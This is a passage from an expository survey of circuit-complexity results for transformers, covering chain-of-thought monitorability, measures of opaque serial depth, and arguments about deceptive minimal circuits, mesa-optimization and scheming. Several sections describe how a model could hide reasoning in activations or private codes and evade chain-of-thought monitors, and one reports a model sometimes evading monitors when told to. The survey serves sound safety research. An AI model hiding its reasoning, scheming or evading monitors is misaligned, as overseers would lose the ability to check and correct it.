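Parity doesn't need signposts, but the format of the intermediate steps still matters. For the input 1101, the model writes "even, odd, even, odd" and stops when it has written one more word than there are 1s in the input. The last word is the answer. At each step, the model only has to compare these two counts and look at the previous word. If it instead wrote the running parity after each bit, it would have to find the matching input bit every time.

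Kraus and colleagues tested these ideas on transformers with 25 million parameters, trained on lengths up to 30 and tested on lengths up to 60. On parity, the format that records changes worked at twice the training length, while an ordinary chain failed. On rearrangements of five objects, signposts extended good performance to about 1.7 times the training length, and adding the record of changes improved it further. These results come from the best three of seven random seeds, so they show what training can achieve but not how well it usually works.

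The researchers also tested three pretrained models, with 7 to 70 billion parameters, on prompts that used numbers as markers. Accuracy generally improved, especially on longer problems. The models were not among the strongest available in 2026. The tasks had at most 30 items, so the experiment shows only that the format helps.

The negative theorem shows that, for some rule relating training length to test length, the idealized learner fails at infinitely many training lengths. It doesn't give a length at which a real model will fail. For a model with a limited context window, one signpost for every two positions is enough, so a large but finite vocabulary could cover the whole window.

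### Comparing mechanisms

Two networks can give the same answers on every tested input but compute them differently, so their answers may differ on other inputs. Researchers can look for differences in the computation by comparing attention patterns, trying to read intermediate results from the activations, or changing part of the input and measuring the effect on each output.

Bai and colleagues used all of these methods. In the model that learned multiplication, first-layer attention picked out pairs of digits and stored information about their products at earlier positions. The second layer retrieved the information needed for each output digit. A simple linear formula could recover the column totals from this model's activations much more accurately than from those of the failed model. Swapping input digits affected the middle output digits in the right way only in the successful model.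 The model trained to predict column totals worked similarly, but one of its attention heads attended to all the relevant digits at once.

For BFS, Saldyt and Kambhampati found a larger difference between learned and compiled networks. The learned networks were highly accurate, but their predictions of the algorithm's intermediate states were good only for the first few steps, and their attention patterns soon differed from those of the compiled network. Across their experiments, accuracy was not strongly related to how closely a network followed the intended algorithm. A proof that the compiled network works on every input therefore doesn't prove that a trained network does, even if the two agree on every test.

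## Arguing from limited depth that a model must write its reasoning down

AI developers run automated monitors that read a model's chain of thought and flag signs of misbehaviour. These monitors help only if the relevant reasoning appears in the text. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) gives two reasons to expect that it will. A model may tend to reason in writing, though further training could remove this tendency. On hard enough tasks, it may also have to write its reasoning down, because the task takes more consecutive steps than one forward pass can perform.

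The necessity argument is the claim that written reasoning is unavoidable, and it relies directly on results about circuit depth. The *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2026), published by the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, cites the argument and recommends that developers treat monitorability as a key metric when they decide what to build and deploy.

### The four premises

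Written out, the argument has four premises:

1. One forward pass can perform only a limited number of operations in sequence.
2. Some dangerous planning needs a longer sequence.
3. The model can continue the sequence only by writing tokens and reading them back.
4. People can understand those tokens.

| Premise | Support | Kind of support |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Limited depth | A circuit that computes the forward pass | Theorem, if the architecture is known |
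| 2. Dangerous planning needs more | Hardness of planning problems in general; tests of what models can do without writing | Conjecture and measurement |
| 3. The rest goes through text | The wiring of an ordinary transformer | Theorem, if the architecture has no other route |
| 4. People understand the text | Tests of real chains of thought | Measurement |

If all four premises hold, some of the planning appears in readable text, but the incriminating part might not. Korbak and colleagues acknowledge that even on hard tasks, the text could contain only harmless-looking reasoning while the rest stays in the activations, the numbers the network computes internally.

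For ordinary transformers, Premise 3 is the most secure of the premises, because only a written token carries results from the top layer back to the bottom. Tools complicate it a little, because a model can write a ten-line program that runs for a billion steps and then read the result. A monitor sees the program but not the steps.

Premise 2 is much weaker. Korbak and colleagues cite Li and colleagues for the claim that language models can do sophisticated multi-step reasoning only with a chain of thought. But Li and colleagues prove a narrower result, that written steps let transformers compute more functions as inputs grow. Their theorem doesn't refer to planning or give a length at which a real model needs to write down its reasoning.

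For planning, *Quantifying the Necessity of Chain of Thought through Opaque Serial Depth* (Brown-Cohen, Lindner and Shah, 2026) cites a 1987 theorem by Christos Papadimitriou and John Tsitsiklis about Markov decision processes, which model a series of choices with partly random outcomes. Finding the best choices is as hard as any problem in P, so circuits of polynomial size and logarithmic depth can't do it in general unless a widely believed conjecture is false. But the theorem is about finding the best solution in the worst cases, and someone planning a theft needs only one plan that works.

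Whether dangerous plans need long sequences is therefore an empirical question. Korbak and colleagues think it likely for harms that require planning ahead and avoiding detection, such as a model copying its own weights to an outside computer. They leave the question open for the most serious harms in general, and they expect some dangerous actions to need little reasoning. A model may also have learned a plan in training and so not need to work one out.

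The question has become more pressing since 2025, when Korbak and colleagues wrote that AI systems were unlikely to manage a sophisticated cyberattack even without safeguards. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its GPT-6 Astra model can, with the right tools and access, find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

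*A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) calls for testing which dangerous things a model can do without its chain of thought. Such tests address premise 2 directly, but their results are hard to interpret. A model may fail without using its full ability, and if it succeeds after a lot of extra training, the ability may have come from that training.

Circuit complexity doesn't support premise 4, because a proof about written steps holds even if the tokens form a private code. The reason to expect readable text is that models first learn to imitate human writing. Later training often rewards only the final answer, which could make the text less readable. *A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes easy-to-run measures of whether the text is legible and whether it covers the reasoning. A stricter test replaces the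 reasoning with a paraphrase. If performance stays the same, the model was probably relying on the ordinary meaning of the words. A drop is harder to interpret, because a paraphrase can hurt performance even when there is no private code, for example through unfamiliar wording.

### Putting a number on the depth of a forward pass

The theorem that places a forward pass in TC0 implies that depth stays constant as the input grows, but it doesn't give a useful figure for a particular model's depth. Counting layers is an imperfect alternative because architectures differ in what happens inside a layer, and it isn't clear whether a normalization step should count as one.

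Brown-Cohen and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, instead define depth through circuits. Each wire carries one number with a fixed number of bits. A gate may add, multiply or compare two numbers, or apply a function such as ReLU to a single number. (The function may consist of several pieces, as long as each piece is smooth enough to have a power series.) The depth of a network is the depth of the shallowest circuit that computes the same function:

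Depth(f) = minimum, over circuits C of polynomial size, of the longest path in C.

"Polynomial" here refers to the number of weights in the network. Without this limit, an enormous lookup table could replace almost any long computation.

Measuring the opaque serial depth of a whole AI system requires first deciding which intermediate values people can read. In an ordinary language model, these are the tokens. Each readable value is a function of earlier readable values, and the opaque serial depth is the largest depth among these functions. A model that writes 10,000 tokens has the same opaque serial depth as one forward pass at the longest context, because the count restarts at each token.

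Unlike TC0 circuits, these circuits have no gate that takes more than two inputs. Adding 1,024 numbers requires a tree of additions 10 levels deep, so depth grows slowly with the length of the text.

Finding the shallowest circuit is generally infeasible. Any correct circuit gives an upper bound, however, and the network's own code already describes one. The algorithm works as follows:

1. Start from a readable value and trace back through the operations that produced it.
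2. Count 1 for each operation on one or two numbers, and log₂ n, rounded up, for a sum or maximum of n numbers. Rearranging numbers costs nothing.
3. Where several paths meet, keep the longest.
4. End a path when it reaches another readable value.
5. Repeat for every readable value and take the largest total.

Brown-Cohen and colleagues apply this to a small network with one input, two hidden layers of four ReLU units and one output:

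| Part | Operations | Depth |
|---|---|---|
| First hidden layer | Multiply (1), ReLU (1) | 2 |
| Second hidden layer | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2), ReLU (1) | 4 |
| Output | Multiply (1), add four numbers (2) | 3 |
| Total | | 9 |

The example also shows how loose an upper bound can be. A ReLU network with a single input computes a function whose graph consists of straight pieces, and the definition allows any such function as one gate, so the network's true depth is 1. No similar shortcut is known for a network with thousands of inputs, but the algorithm would not find one if it existed.

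For Google's Gemma 3 models, Brown-Cohen and colleagues calculated the bounds by hand, with T as the number of tokens:

| Model | Layers | Upper bound | At maximum context |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 1B | 26 | 4,370 + 8 log₂ T | 4,490 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 34 | 6,036 + 10 log₂ T | 6,206 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 48 | 8,482 + 16 log₂ T | 8,754 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 62 | 11,322 + 20 log₂ T | 11,662 |

Context length has little effect on depth because most layers attend only to a window of recent tokens. In the 1B model, 22 layers have a window of 512 tokens, and each adds 169 to the depth. The other four attend to the whole text, and each adds 151 + 2 log₂ T, where T is the number of tokens in the context. With 32,768 tokens, log₂ T is 15, so the 26 layers add up to 4,442. The first and last steps of the network contribute the remaining 48.

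Brown-Cohen and colleagues also released a program that computes such bounds in seconds, while calculating them by hand took hours. For Gemma 3, the program's bounds are 27% to 29% higher than the hand-calculated ones because it misses some ways to shorten the circuit.

### What an upper bound can't show

In each Gemma 3 1B layer with a 512-token window, normalization accounts for 82 of the 169 operations on the longest path. These operations mostly add up squares and rescale the result, so the model's depth of 4,490 doesn't mean that it can take 4,490 steps of reasoning.

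Some tasks that look long and sequential also need little depth. For example, the doubling method described earlier composes 262,144 rearrangements of five objects in 18 layers. So the number of steps a person would list in a plan doesn't determine the depth of the computation that finds it.

To prove that a task doesn't fit into a forward pass, we would need a lower bound on the depth the task requires that exceeds the upper bound on the model's depth. Existing lower bounds are far too small. For circuits of two-input AND and OR gates plus NOT gates, the best proven lower bound on depth for an explicit problem in NP is about 3 log₂ n, or about 60 for an input of a million bits. Gemma's gates are also more powerful, since each operates on entire numbers instead of single bits. So nobody can currently prove that a given problem in NP, at a realistic size, is too deep for Gemma 3 1B.

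An upper bound is still useful to someone who wants to limit hidden reasoning, because the true depth can't exceed it. The bound is most informative when a change of architecture multiplies it by a thousand.

### Recurrence, latent reasoning and opaque memory

Brown-Cohen and colleagues derive bounds for several architectures. In the table, L is the number of layers, D is the number of entries in a vector, T is the number of tokens and C is the number of steps in the chain of thought. The formulas leave out constant factors.

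| Architecture | Opaque serial depth at most proportional to | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary transformer | L(log T + log D) | Every token interrupts the count |
| Recurrent network | (L + T) log D | A hidden state passes from token to token |
| Latent chain of thought | LC(log T + log D) | A vector returns to the first layer at every step |
| Opaque memory that persists between conversations | No bound in terms of L, D and T | Each entry can build on earlier entries |

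If Gemma 3 1B fed back its final vectors for 1,000 steps instead of writing tokens, and people couldn't read those vectors, the bound would rise from 4,490 to about 4.5 million. In the recurrent network, L and T are added instead of multiplied. Its hidden state stays in the same layer as it moves to the next token, so a path can go up through the layers only once.

Opaque memory removes the bound on depth because a model can retrieve a stored vector, process it further and store the result. After a year of use, an entry could be the product of millions of forward passes with no text in between. If the memory consists of readable notes, the bound doesn't change.

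Text diffusion models repeatedly revise a whole draft. If each draft counts as readable, their depth is only that of one revision. But if one draft gives the answer as 8 and the next gives it as 7, a reader learns that the model changed its answer but not why. Brown-Cohen and colleagues note that a chain of thought often sets out the reasoning itself, an advantage that their measure doesn't capture.

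### Does a mixture of experts reduce depth?

A mixture-of-experts model replaces each large feedforward network with many smaller ones, called experts, and uses only a few of them for each token. Brown-Cohen and colleagues compared one such design with Gemma 3 12B, a dense model, which uses all its weights for every token. They concluded that mixtures of experts are likely to have lower depth. But the two models differ in several other ways:

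| | Mixture of experts | Gemma 3 12B |
|---|---|---|
| Weights used per token | 11.4 billion | About 12 billion |
| Layers | 28 | 48 |
| Entries per vector | 2,048 | 3,840 |
| Tokens of context | 512 | About 128,000 |
| Bound from the program | 4,096 | 11,268 |

The by-hand formula roughly shows how much these differences matter. A dense model with Gemma's design but with 28 layers, vectors of 2,048 entries and 512 tokens of context would have a depth bound of about 4,720, assuming attention heads of 128 entries and a feedforward width of 8,192. The bound for Gemma 3 12B is 8,754. The smaller dimensions alone lower the bound by nearly half, mostly because there are fewer layers.

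Gemma also normalizes the output of each attention and feedforward part, which many transformers don't do. Without this normalization, the bound for the smaller dense model falls to about 3,770, so the experts may explain little or none of the difference.

The conclusion could still be right for a less direct reason. A developer who wants more weights can add experts instead of layers, so mixture-of-experts models may tend to be shallower than dense models of similar ability. Testing this would require comparing many models in use, all with the same context length.

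### Redwood's stricter rules for readable steps

Brown-Cohen and colleagues let the user decide which values are readable. Sheffield, Westover and colleagues (2026) offer fixed rules instead in *An Operationalization of Opaque Serial Depth*. Their organization, Redwood Research, wants companies to report depth publicly, and a company could report a lower figure by calling more values readable if it made that decision itself.

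Under these rules, an output interrupts the count if it meets three conditions:

- The model first learned to produce it by imitating material that people understand, such as text, code or images.
- Later training did not add new kinds of output, such as vectors or invented tokens.
- Nobody modified the model to treat the output as a different kind of data, for example as an encoding of another model's activations.

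Training must also not pass gradients back through the output, since doing so could turn the output into a code that only the network uses. Sheffield and colleagues call the resulting measure NLS depth, short for "natural-language-rooted node"-separated depth.

The rules don't require the text to remain understandable, so NLS depth doesn't change if reinforcement learning turns a chain of thought into gibberish. Sheffield and colleagues designed it this way so that a company can calculate NLS depth before training begins. A low NLS depth is therefore evidence for premises 1 and 3, but not for premise 4, which needs other tests.

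The two papers can give very different depths for the same model. Some methods feed a weighted mixture of possible tokens back into the model instead of choosing one. Brown-Cohen and colleagues would count these mixtures as readable, because they consist of ordinary tokens and the model's training is unchanged. Sheffield and colleagues treat them as a new kind of output. Over 1,000 steps, the two depths differ by a factor of 1,000.

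Sheffield and colleagues also use different gates. A gate can compute any function of two 32-bit values, and a circuit can have at most 10^26 gates. This allows shallower circuits in three ways:

- Two 16-bit numbers fit on one wire, so the first gates in a sum can combine four numbers at once.
- One gate can multiply two inputs by fixed weights, add the results and apply ReLU.
- Many normalization steps can run alongside other operations.

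With these shortcuts, the bound for Gemma 3 1B falls from 4,490 to 1,954. Layers with a 512-token window contribute 73 each, layers that attend to the whole text contribute 79 each, and the final step contributes 32. A reported depth therefore means little without the rules used to calculate it. Sheffield and colleagues recommend that companies with secret architectures report depth as a multiple of a public model's, calculating both in the same way.

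For a standard transformer with L layers, vectors of d entries and S tokens, NLS depth is roughly

L(4 log₂ d + log₂ S + 17),

with the logarithms rounded up. A model with 100 layers, 8,192 entries and a million tokens of context comes out at about 8,900. Doubling the layers doubles this figure, while doubling the width adds only 400.

This formula helps explain why depth has grown slowly in open models. Sheffield and colleagues found that NLS depth rises roughly with the fourth root of the number of weights used per token, so a model that uses 16 times as many weights has about twice the depth. No open model that reasons in text has an NLS depth above 17,000. If training compute keeps growing fivefold each year and developers follow standard scaling rules, depth would grow by about 22% a year and double every three to four years.

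Two recent models are much deeper than is usual for their number of layers. One of them, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, repeats a normalization procedure many times in each of its 61 layers, which adds 12,200 to the longest path. The procedure works on only 16 numbers at a time and has no learned weights, so it can't carry out a hidden plan. Sheffield and colleagues consider it a flaw in their measure that it counts these steps.

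They are more concerned about Kimi-K3, which uses a form of recurrence. Models of this kind usually update a hidden state one token at a time, but a circuit can compute the same result in parallel with much less depth, so NLS depth increases only moderately. The same is true of Mamba, another recurrent design. For such models, the recurrent bound in the previous table, which grows in proportion to T, is far too high.

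The measure also depends on what counts as part of the system. Sheffield and colleagues exclude the training process, but they warn that a shallow model trained to imitate a deeper one might acquire skills it couldn't have learned by itself, and they ask companies to disclose such training.

### The dispute over GPT-6 Astra

In early September 2026, shortly before OpenAI released Astra, The Information reported that part of the model uses recurrent depth, or looping. *Safety experts warn novel design of OpenAI's Astra model could make future…* (Kahn, 2026) describes the reaction. Steven Adler, a former OpenAI safety researcher, wrote that if the report was true, OpenAI seemed to be crossing one of the industry's few red lines. Other critics worried less about Astra itself than about rivals copying the method and using many more loops.

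OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, replied that the depth of the computation graph in its current frontier models, including Astra, is "within a factor of two of GPT-4", and promised more detail later. Kahn also writes that OpenAI researchers said the company had limited its use of looping to keep the model's reasoning legible, which would confirm that Astra loops to some extent. Sheffield and colleagues say only that some reporting suggests that Astra may loop. The section on training in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes reinforcement learning and written reasoning but not the architecture. The claim that Astra loops therefore rests on a press report with partial support from OpenAI, and the number of loops and the layers they cover are not confirmed.

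Kahn's explanation of looping could also mislead readers, because he writes that a looped model's only natural-language output is its final answer. Loops happen within a forward pass, and a looped model can still write a chain of thought between passes. OpenAI says that it monitors Astra's chain of thought.

If Pachocki's figure describes everything Astra computes between readable tokens, looping in itself is not much cause for alarm, because running 60 layers twice gives about the same depth as running 120 layers once. But the comparison with GPT-4 leaves out the models in between. Sheffield and colleagues think OpenAI's best models before Astra may have been about as deep as GPT-4 or somewhat shallower, in which case Astra could be two or three times as deep as its predecessors. At the rate they project for ordinary transformers, an increase that large would take about three and a half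 to five and a half years.

Another objection concerns the cache, where a transformer stores the key and value vectors for earlier tokens to avoid recomputing them. In an ordinary transformer, each layer reads only the vectors from the same layer, so information can't move from later layers to earlier ones. Some looped designs save memory by letting different loops share cache storage, which can let information pass from later loops to earlier ones.

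Suppose a model runs four loops per token but has storage for only two. Loop 3 overwrites the vectors that loop 1 stored, so at the next token, loop 1 reads loop 3's vectors instead. The longest hidden chain grows by about two loops with every token. After 1,000 tokens, it is about 2,000 loops long, although no token received more than four. The written text could be irrelevant to this computation.

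Sheffield and colleagues agree that sharing storage between loops would make depth grow in proportion to the number of tokens. That growth would break premise 3. Pachocki didn't specify in his brief statement whether he measured depth for one token or for a whole answer, or how Astra stores its vectors, so his statement doesn't rule this out. That is a reason to ask for the design of the cache, but it isn't evidence that Astra shares storage this way.

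### Why Astra became harder to monitor

OpenAI's tests found that Astra is less monitorable than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra's chain of thought is less likely to contain incriminating information, and the model has more control over what it writes there. The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model* quotes the system card as reporting lower monitorability "across most output token lengths". Earlier models mostly struggled to evade monitors on tasks that required written reasoning, but OpenAI reports that Astra can sometimes do so when told to.

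The cause is unclear. Sheffield and colleagues say the public evidence is consistent with greater depth being a significant factor. Pachocki expects monitoring to become harder for reasons that don't depend on changes in architecture. Both could be right. A model may write less because each forward pass can do more, and training can improve what a pass does without adding depth. It may also write less about its misbehaviour because its habits have changed, even though it still needs to write to solve hard problems. A test that checks whether incriminating information appears in the text can't distinguish between these explanations.

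OpenAI uses a version of the necessity argument to interpret the results. It has seen no evidence that Astra hides reasoning inside ordinary-looking text, and it infers that the risk of evasion may be largely limited to tasks that need little reasoning. That would be reassuring if the most harmful tasks needed a lot of reasoning, which is premise 2. The inference also weakens as models learn to do more in a single pass.

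OpenAI could test this more directly if Astra's number of loops can be changed. It could run the same tasks with one loop, two and more, and measure how well the model performs without writing out its reasoning and how much incriminating information appears when it does write. If extra loops improved performance without written reasoning and reduced monitorability, depth would be a likely cause. If monitorability was equally low at every setting, OpenAI would have to look for the cause in training. A model trained with several loops may work badly with one, so the most reliable comparison would use versions trained separately at each depth.

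## Arguments from the existence of a dangerous or a safe network

Universality theorems show that some networks pass every test and then misbehave, and that others resist every small manipulation of their inputs. For any finite list of test inputs, there is a network that behaves well on all inputs and another that behaves well on the list and badly everywhere else. We may worry that training will produce the dangerous kind or hope to build the safe kind, but since both exist, existence alone gives no reason to expect either.

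The strength of such an argument depends on how large the network is, how much of weight space (the set of all possible weights) produces it, and whether training tends to reach it. It also depends on whether someone designed the task to make the proof work.

### Can the smallest circuit have aims of its own?

Suppose we search for a circuit that has predicted well in the past and rely on its future predictions. The search might return what Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, calls a daemon, a system that pursues its own aims and predicts well only because that serves them. It may later make false predictions if those serve its aims better. In *Open question* (2018), Christiano asked whether the search can still return a daemon if we always choose the smallest circuit that solves the problem.

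He suspected not. A daemon has to work out whether it should predict well. If we replace that reasoning with a fixed "yes", we get a smaller circuit that predicts just as well and never decides to stop. This argument is hard to turn into a proof because nobody has a precise definition of a daemon, and because a daemon's reasoning could be mixed in with the rest of the computation or even cryptographically scrambled. In that case, the smaller circuit might still exist, but no efficient procedure could extract it.

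The smallest circuit isn't necessarily the one with the shortest description, because a short program that repeats a simple loop a billion times needs an enormous circuit. Christiano was already fairly convinced that daemons are a problem for Solomonoff induction, an idealized predictor that favours short programs however long they run. Limiting the number of gates seemed safer because it leaves no room for unnecessary reasoning.

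Evan Hubinger argued in *Are minimal circuits deceptive?* (2019) that this limit is not enough. His argument goes as follows:

1. For some set of tasks, the smallest circuit that reaches a given average score works by searching for a policy (a rule for choosing actions) and then running it.
2. On at least one of these tasks, the search finds a policy that behaves deceptively.
3. We can merge the set into a single task that starts by picking one of the original tasks at random. The average score on the merged task is the average over the set, so the same circuit is still the smallest one that reaches it.
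4. There is therefore a single task whose smallest circuit behaves deceptively.

Only the merging step has a proof. A commenter pointed out that the same proof would work equally well for any other property in place of deception. The argument therefore depends on the first two premises.

For the first, Hubinger suggests tasks such as classifying an image according to a given set of training data. A circuit could store all the answers in a table, but the table grows with the number of tasks, while a learning algorithm stays about the same size. Another reader objected that people train image classifiers because they can't write one down directly, whereas the smallest circuit isn't limited by what people know and could contain the finished policy without having to search for it. Hubinger replied that for a large enough set of problems, such as finding the minimum of any convex function, it's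 hard to beat an algorithm like gradient descent.

His reply is convincing when the training data are part of the input, because no single finished policy suits every dataset. But a circuit can learn from data without searching through policies that might have aims. The attention layer described below, for instance, fits a linear model to its examples by computing one weighted sum.

The second premise depends on an earlier argument about simplicity. The search that takes the least computation may favour simple policies over those that take the least computation to run. Hubinger argues that the simplest program for a complex task is probably a compact optimizer, and that most simple objectives aren't the ones we want. Such an optimizer might perform well in training in order to be selected. He adds that this reasoning "does not straightforwardly generalize to actual machine learning systems".

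The post assumes, but doesn't prove, that selecting for simplicity is dangerous. But it does identify a gap in the proposed safeguard. A limit on the size of the whole circuit doesn't put the same pressure on each policy the circuit finds, so the limit can't guarantee safety by itself.

A reader of Christiano's post gave an example that needs no search. The task is to predict what a person will say after thinking for n steps, where n is at most 100. The obvious circuit simulates 100 steps and selects the answer at step n. A smaller circuit leaves out the selector and always gives the answer at step 100. It still passes every test if the simulated person uses the extra steps to change the answer only on inputs that can't occur in training. But the task itself includes a strategic agent, so the example is weak evidence about ordinary tasks.

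Neither post shows that gradient descent produces deceptive networks, or how much of weight space such networks occupy. Gradient descent changes the weights of a network whose size is fixed, so a deceptive set of weights takes as many operations to run as an honest one. Christiano thought his question mattered little in itself, because almost all realistic learning methods strongly favour simplicity, for example by using the same weights in many places.

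### A gradient step inside an attention layer

*Risks from Learned Optimization in Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Hubinger, van Merwijk and colleagues, 2019) uses the term mesa-optimization for when a learned model is itself an optimizer. Transformers provide a simple example through in-context learning, in which a language model picks up a task from examples in the prompt without any change to its weights. *Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent* (von Oswald, Niklasson and colleagues, 2022) showed that one attention layer can do this by carrying out a step of gradient descent.

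Suppose the prompt contains N examples with inputs xᵢ and outputs yᵢ, and a linear model predicts Wx for an input x. The loss is the squared error

L(W) = (1/2N) Σᵢ ‖Wxᵢ − yᵢ‖².

One step of gradient descent with learning rate η changes W by

ΔW = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)xᵢᵀ.

The prediction for a new input x therefore changes by

ΔW·x = −(η/N) Σᵢ (Wxᵢ − yᵢ)(xᵢ·x).

This is attention without the softmax, where xᵢ·x is the score between a key and a query, and the error Wxᵢ − yᵢ is the value. In a layer that does this computation, each token holds a pair (xⱼ, yⱼ). The key and query matrices copy the x part, the value matrix computes the error, and an output matrix multiplies the sum by η/N. The layer then adds −ΔW·xⱼ to the y part of every token. If the token for the new input starts with −Wx in its y part, it ends with −(W + ΔW)x. Reversing the sign gives the prediction after one gradient step.

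For example, take W = 0, η = 0.2, the examples (1, 2) and (2, 4), and the new input 3. The errors are −2 and −4, and the scores are 3 and 6, so the weighted sum is −6 − 24 = −30. Multiplying by η/N = 0.1 and reversing the sign gives a prediction of 3. One step of gradient descent moves W from 0 to 1, which gives the same prediction. The right answer is 6, because both examples fit y = 2x. The layer also subtracts its predictions for the examples from their outputs, leaving 1 and 2. A second layer can then take another step, which raises the prediction to 4.5, and a third raises it to 5.25.

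Training can produce this tiny construction. Von Oswald and colleagues trained a single attention layer without softmax on random regression tasks, mostly with ten examples and ten-dimensional inputs. The layer's predictions matched those of one gradient step, even on inputs from a wider range than it was trained on. After a simple rescaling, the trained weights were so close to the constructed ones that averaging the two left the loss unchanged.

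The match is less simple for deeper networks. Transformers with several layers generally did better than plain gradient descent with one step per layer, and behaved like a variant that also transforms the inputs at each step. The agreement was weaker with softmax and layer normalization. *Transformers Learn to Achieve Second-Order Convergence Rates for In-Context Linear Regression* (2023) also found that trained transformers improve faster than plain gradient descent. Near the solution, second-order methods such as Newton's roughly double the number of correct digits at each step, while gradient descent adds a roughly fixed number. So a deep transformer may not be doing gradient descent, even on linear regression.

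### Do pretrained language models work this way?

*Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?* (Shen, Mishra and Khashabi, 2023) points out that two claims are easy to confuse. The first is that, for a given task, some transformer weights make in-context learning equivalent to gradient descent. The second is that ordinary pretraining produces weights that do this for every task. The regression experiments don't establish the second claim, because they train the model on sequences of regression examples instead of text.

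Shen and colleagues looked for signs of the construction in LLaMa-7B, a language model whose vectors have 4,096 entries. If the x and y parts each had that size, more than 99.99% of the entries in the key and query matrices would be zero. The real matrices have a far smaller share of near-zero entries. This is weak evidence against the construction, because the two matrices affect the layer's output only through their product, and two dense matrices can have a sparse product.

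They also compared how the two methods respond to the order of the examples. Gradient descent on the average loss ignores order, while a language model's answers can change when the same examples are reordered. They confirmed this in LLaMa-7B with ten orderings of eight examples from a news classification task. The result rules out exact equivalence between the two methods, but a model that took approximate gradient steps and gave more weight to recent examples would also be sensitive to order.

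Finally, Shen and colleagues compared prompting LLaMa-7B with examples to fine-tuning it on them. The two methods differed in performance and in how they changed the model's output probabilities. The researchers fine-tuned either the whole model or selected parts of it, so the comparison doesn't rule out that prompting works through gradient steps on a small model encoded in the activations. They conclude that the equivalence between in-context learning and gradient descent is still an open hypothesis.

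More recent work strengthens the results for regression. *Transformers Learn to Implement Multi-step Gradient Descent with Chain of Thought* (2025) trains transformers to find the weight vector through several explicit gradient steps, instead of only predicting the answer for a new input. *Context Collapse* (2026) summarizes a theorem by Ahn and colleagues that the best transformer for their regression setting performs one step of preconditioned gradient descent, which uses different step sizes in different directions. The theorem explains why training on that task should favour weights that implement this step. Neither result shows what happens in a model trained on ordinary text.

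Von Oswald and colleagues call their trained transformers mesa-optimizers, but these networks reduce the squared error on the examples in the prompt and don't compare plans or represent goals in the outside world. The construction shows that a forward pass can contain an optimization algorithm. Arguing that such an algorithm is dangerous also requires evidence that it has a harmful objective and can pursue it.

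### Robust classifiers that exist but are hard to learn

An adversarial example is an input altered slightly to make a classifier get it wrong. A robust classifier gives the same answer throughout a small region around each input. Interval analysis can sometimes certify this by calculating a range of possible values for each unit, layer by layer. The ranges can be too wide because the method doesn't account for how the units' values depend on each other. For x between 0 and 1, the network 2·ReLU(x) − ReLU(x) outputs x, but interval analysis subtracts a number between 0 and 1 from a number between 0 and 2 and gives a range from −1 to 2. For ReLU(x), which computes the same function, it gives the correct range, from 0 to 1.

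In 2019 Maximilian Baader, Matthew Mirman and Martin Vechev proved that for every continuous function on a bounded, closed region and every δ > 0, some ReLU network approximates the function and lets interval analysis find the function's minimum and maximum over any box of inputs to within δ. So if a robust classifier exists, there is also a network that approximates it and that interval analysis can certify as robust.

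The proof gives no practical way to build a robust network. It uses a grid of bumps, like the earlier construction for continuous functions. With only two grid values per pixel, the grid for a 28 × 28 image has 2^784 points, or about 10^236. The theorem also starts from a function that already classifies inputs robustly, and learning that function from data is a separate problem.

In 2018, Sébastien Bubeck, Eric Price and Ilya Razenshteyn proved that for a broad set of tasks, if a robust classifier exists, relatively few examples are enough to find one, given unlimited computing time. They then constructed a task for which finding one efficiently is much harder.

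In their task, one feature reveals the label, but only by a tiny margin. A linear classifier can easily learn to use this feature, but a tiny change to the input can then make it misclassify. The two classes also differ by a wide margin along a secret direction, which a robust classifier could use. In other directions this difference is almost undetectable. Algorithms that use only approximate averages over the data can't find the secret direction efficiently, for much the same reason that gradient descent fails on secret parities. Bubeck, Price and Razenshteyn later constructed a similar task with Yin Tat Lee that is hard for every efficient algorithm, under a standard cryptographic assumption.

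These results show that we can't always train a robust network, even when one exists and we have enough data. They don't show that robust image recognition is infeasible, because the hard tasks were designed to hide the robust feature. In photographs, the shape of an object is often a robust feature, and people use it without knowing any secret.

### What counting networks can show

Another argument from existence relies on counting. Joe Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs* discusses schemers, which are models that behave well in training so that they can gain power later and pursue other aims. Almost any long-term aim could motivate scheming, while a model that performs well without scheming needs a fairly specific aim. The counting argument concludes that training will probably produce a schemer because schemers outnumber the other possible models that perform well.

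*Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom* (Nora Belrose and Quintin Pope, 2024) applies the same reasoning to overfitting. There are 100 million ordered pairs of numbers from 0000 to 9999, and 19,999 possible sums. If a network trains on 992 of these addition problems, an enormous number of functions fit the training data, and almost all of them are wrong on nearly every other problem. By the counting argument, the network should fail on new problems, yet trained networks generalize.

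Networks that fit their training data but fail on new data do exist. Belrose and Pope cite work by Tom Goldstein and colleagues, who searched for such networks by rewarding mistakes on images outside the training set. The resulting classifiers were almost perfect on the training images but less than 53% accurate on new ones, where guessing gives 50%. Ordinary training reached 98.5% accuracy on new images, even though the bad networks were nearby in weight space.

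Belrose and Pope blame the principle of indifference, which assigns equal probability to every possibility when we have no reason to favour any. They also argue that an AI's goals are only a way of describing its behaviour, so it makes no sense to treat training as a random choice among goals. They estimate the probability of scheming emerging spontaneously at perhaps 0.1% or less. The overfitting example doesn't support such a low estimate by itself, because refuting one argument for scheming isn't evidence that scheming is rare.

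Hubinger replied that the count should cover programs or weights instead of functions. If the data points lie on a line, a program that draws the line is short, which leaves much of its code free to vary without affecting the output. A program that memorizes the points leaves less of its code free. A count of programs therefore favours the line, and the comparison with overfitting fails.

A single threshold gate shows how much this choice matters. With two inputs, a gate can compute 14 of the 16 Boolean functions, and two of those 14 always give the same output. If we choose uniformly from the 14, we get one of these two about 14% of the time. If we instead draw both weights and the threshold from a standard normal distribution, we get one of them about 55% of the time. AND, another of the 14, comes up in only about 1.5% of these draws.

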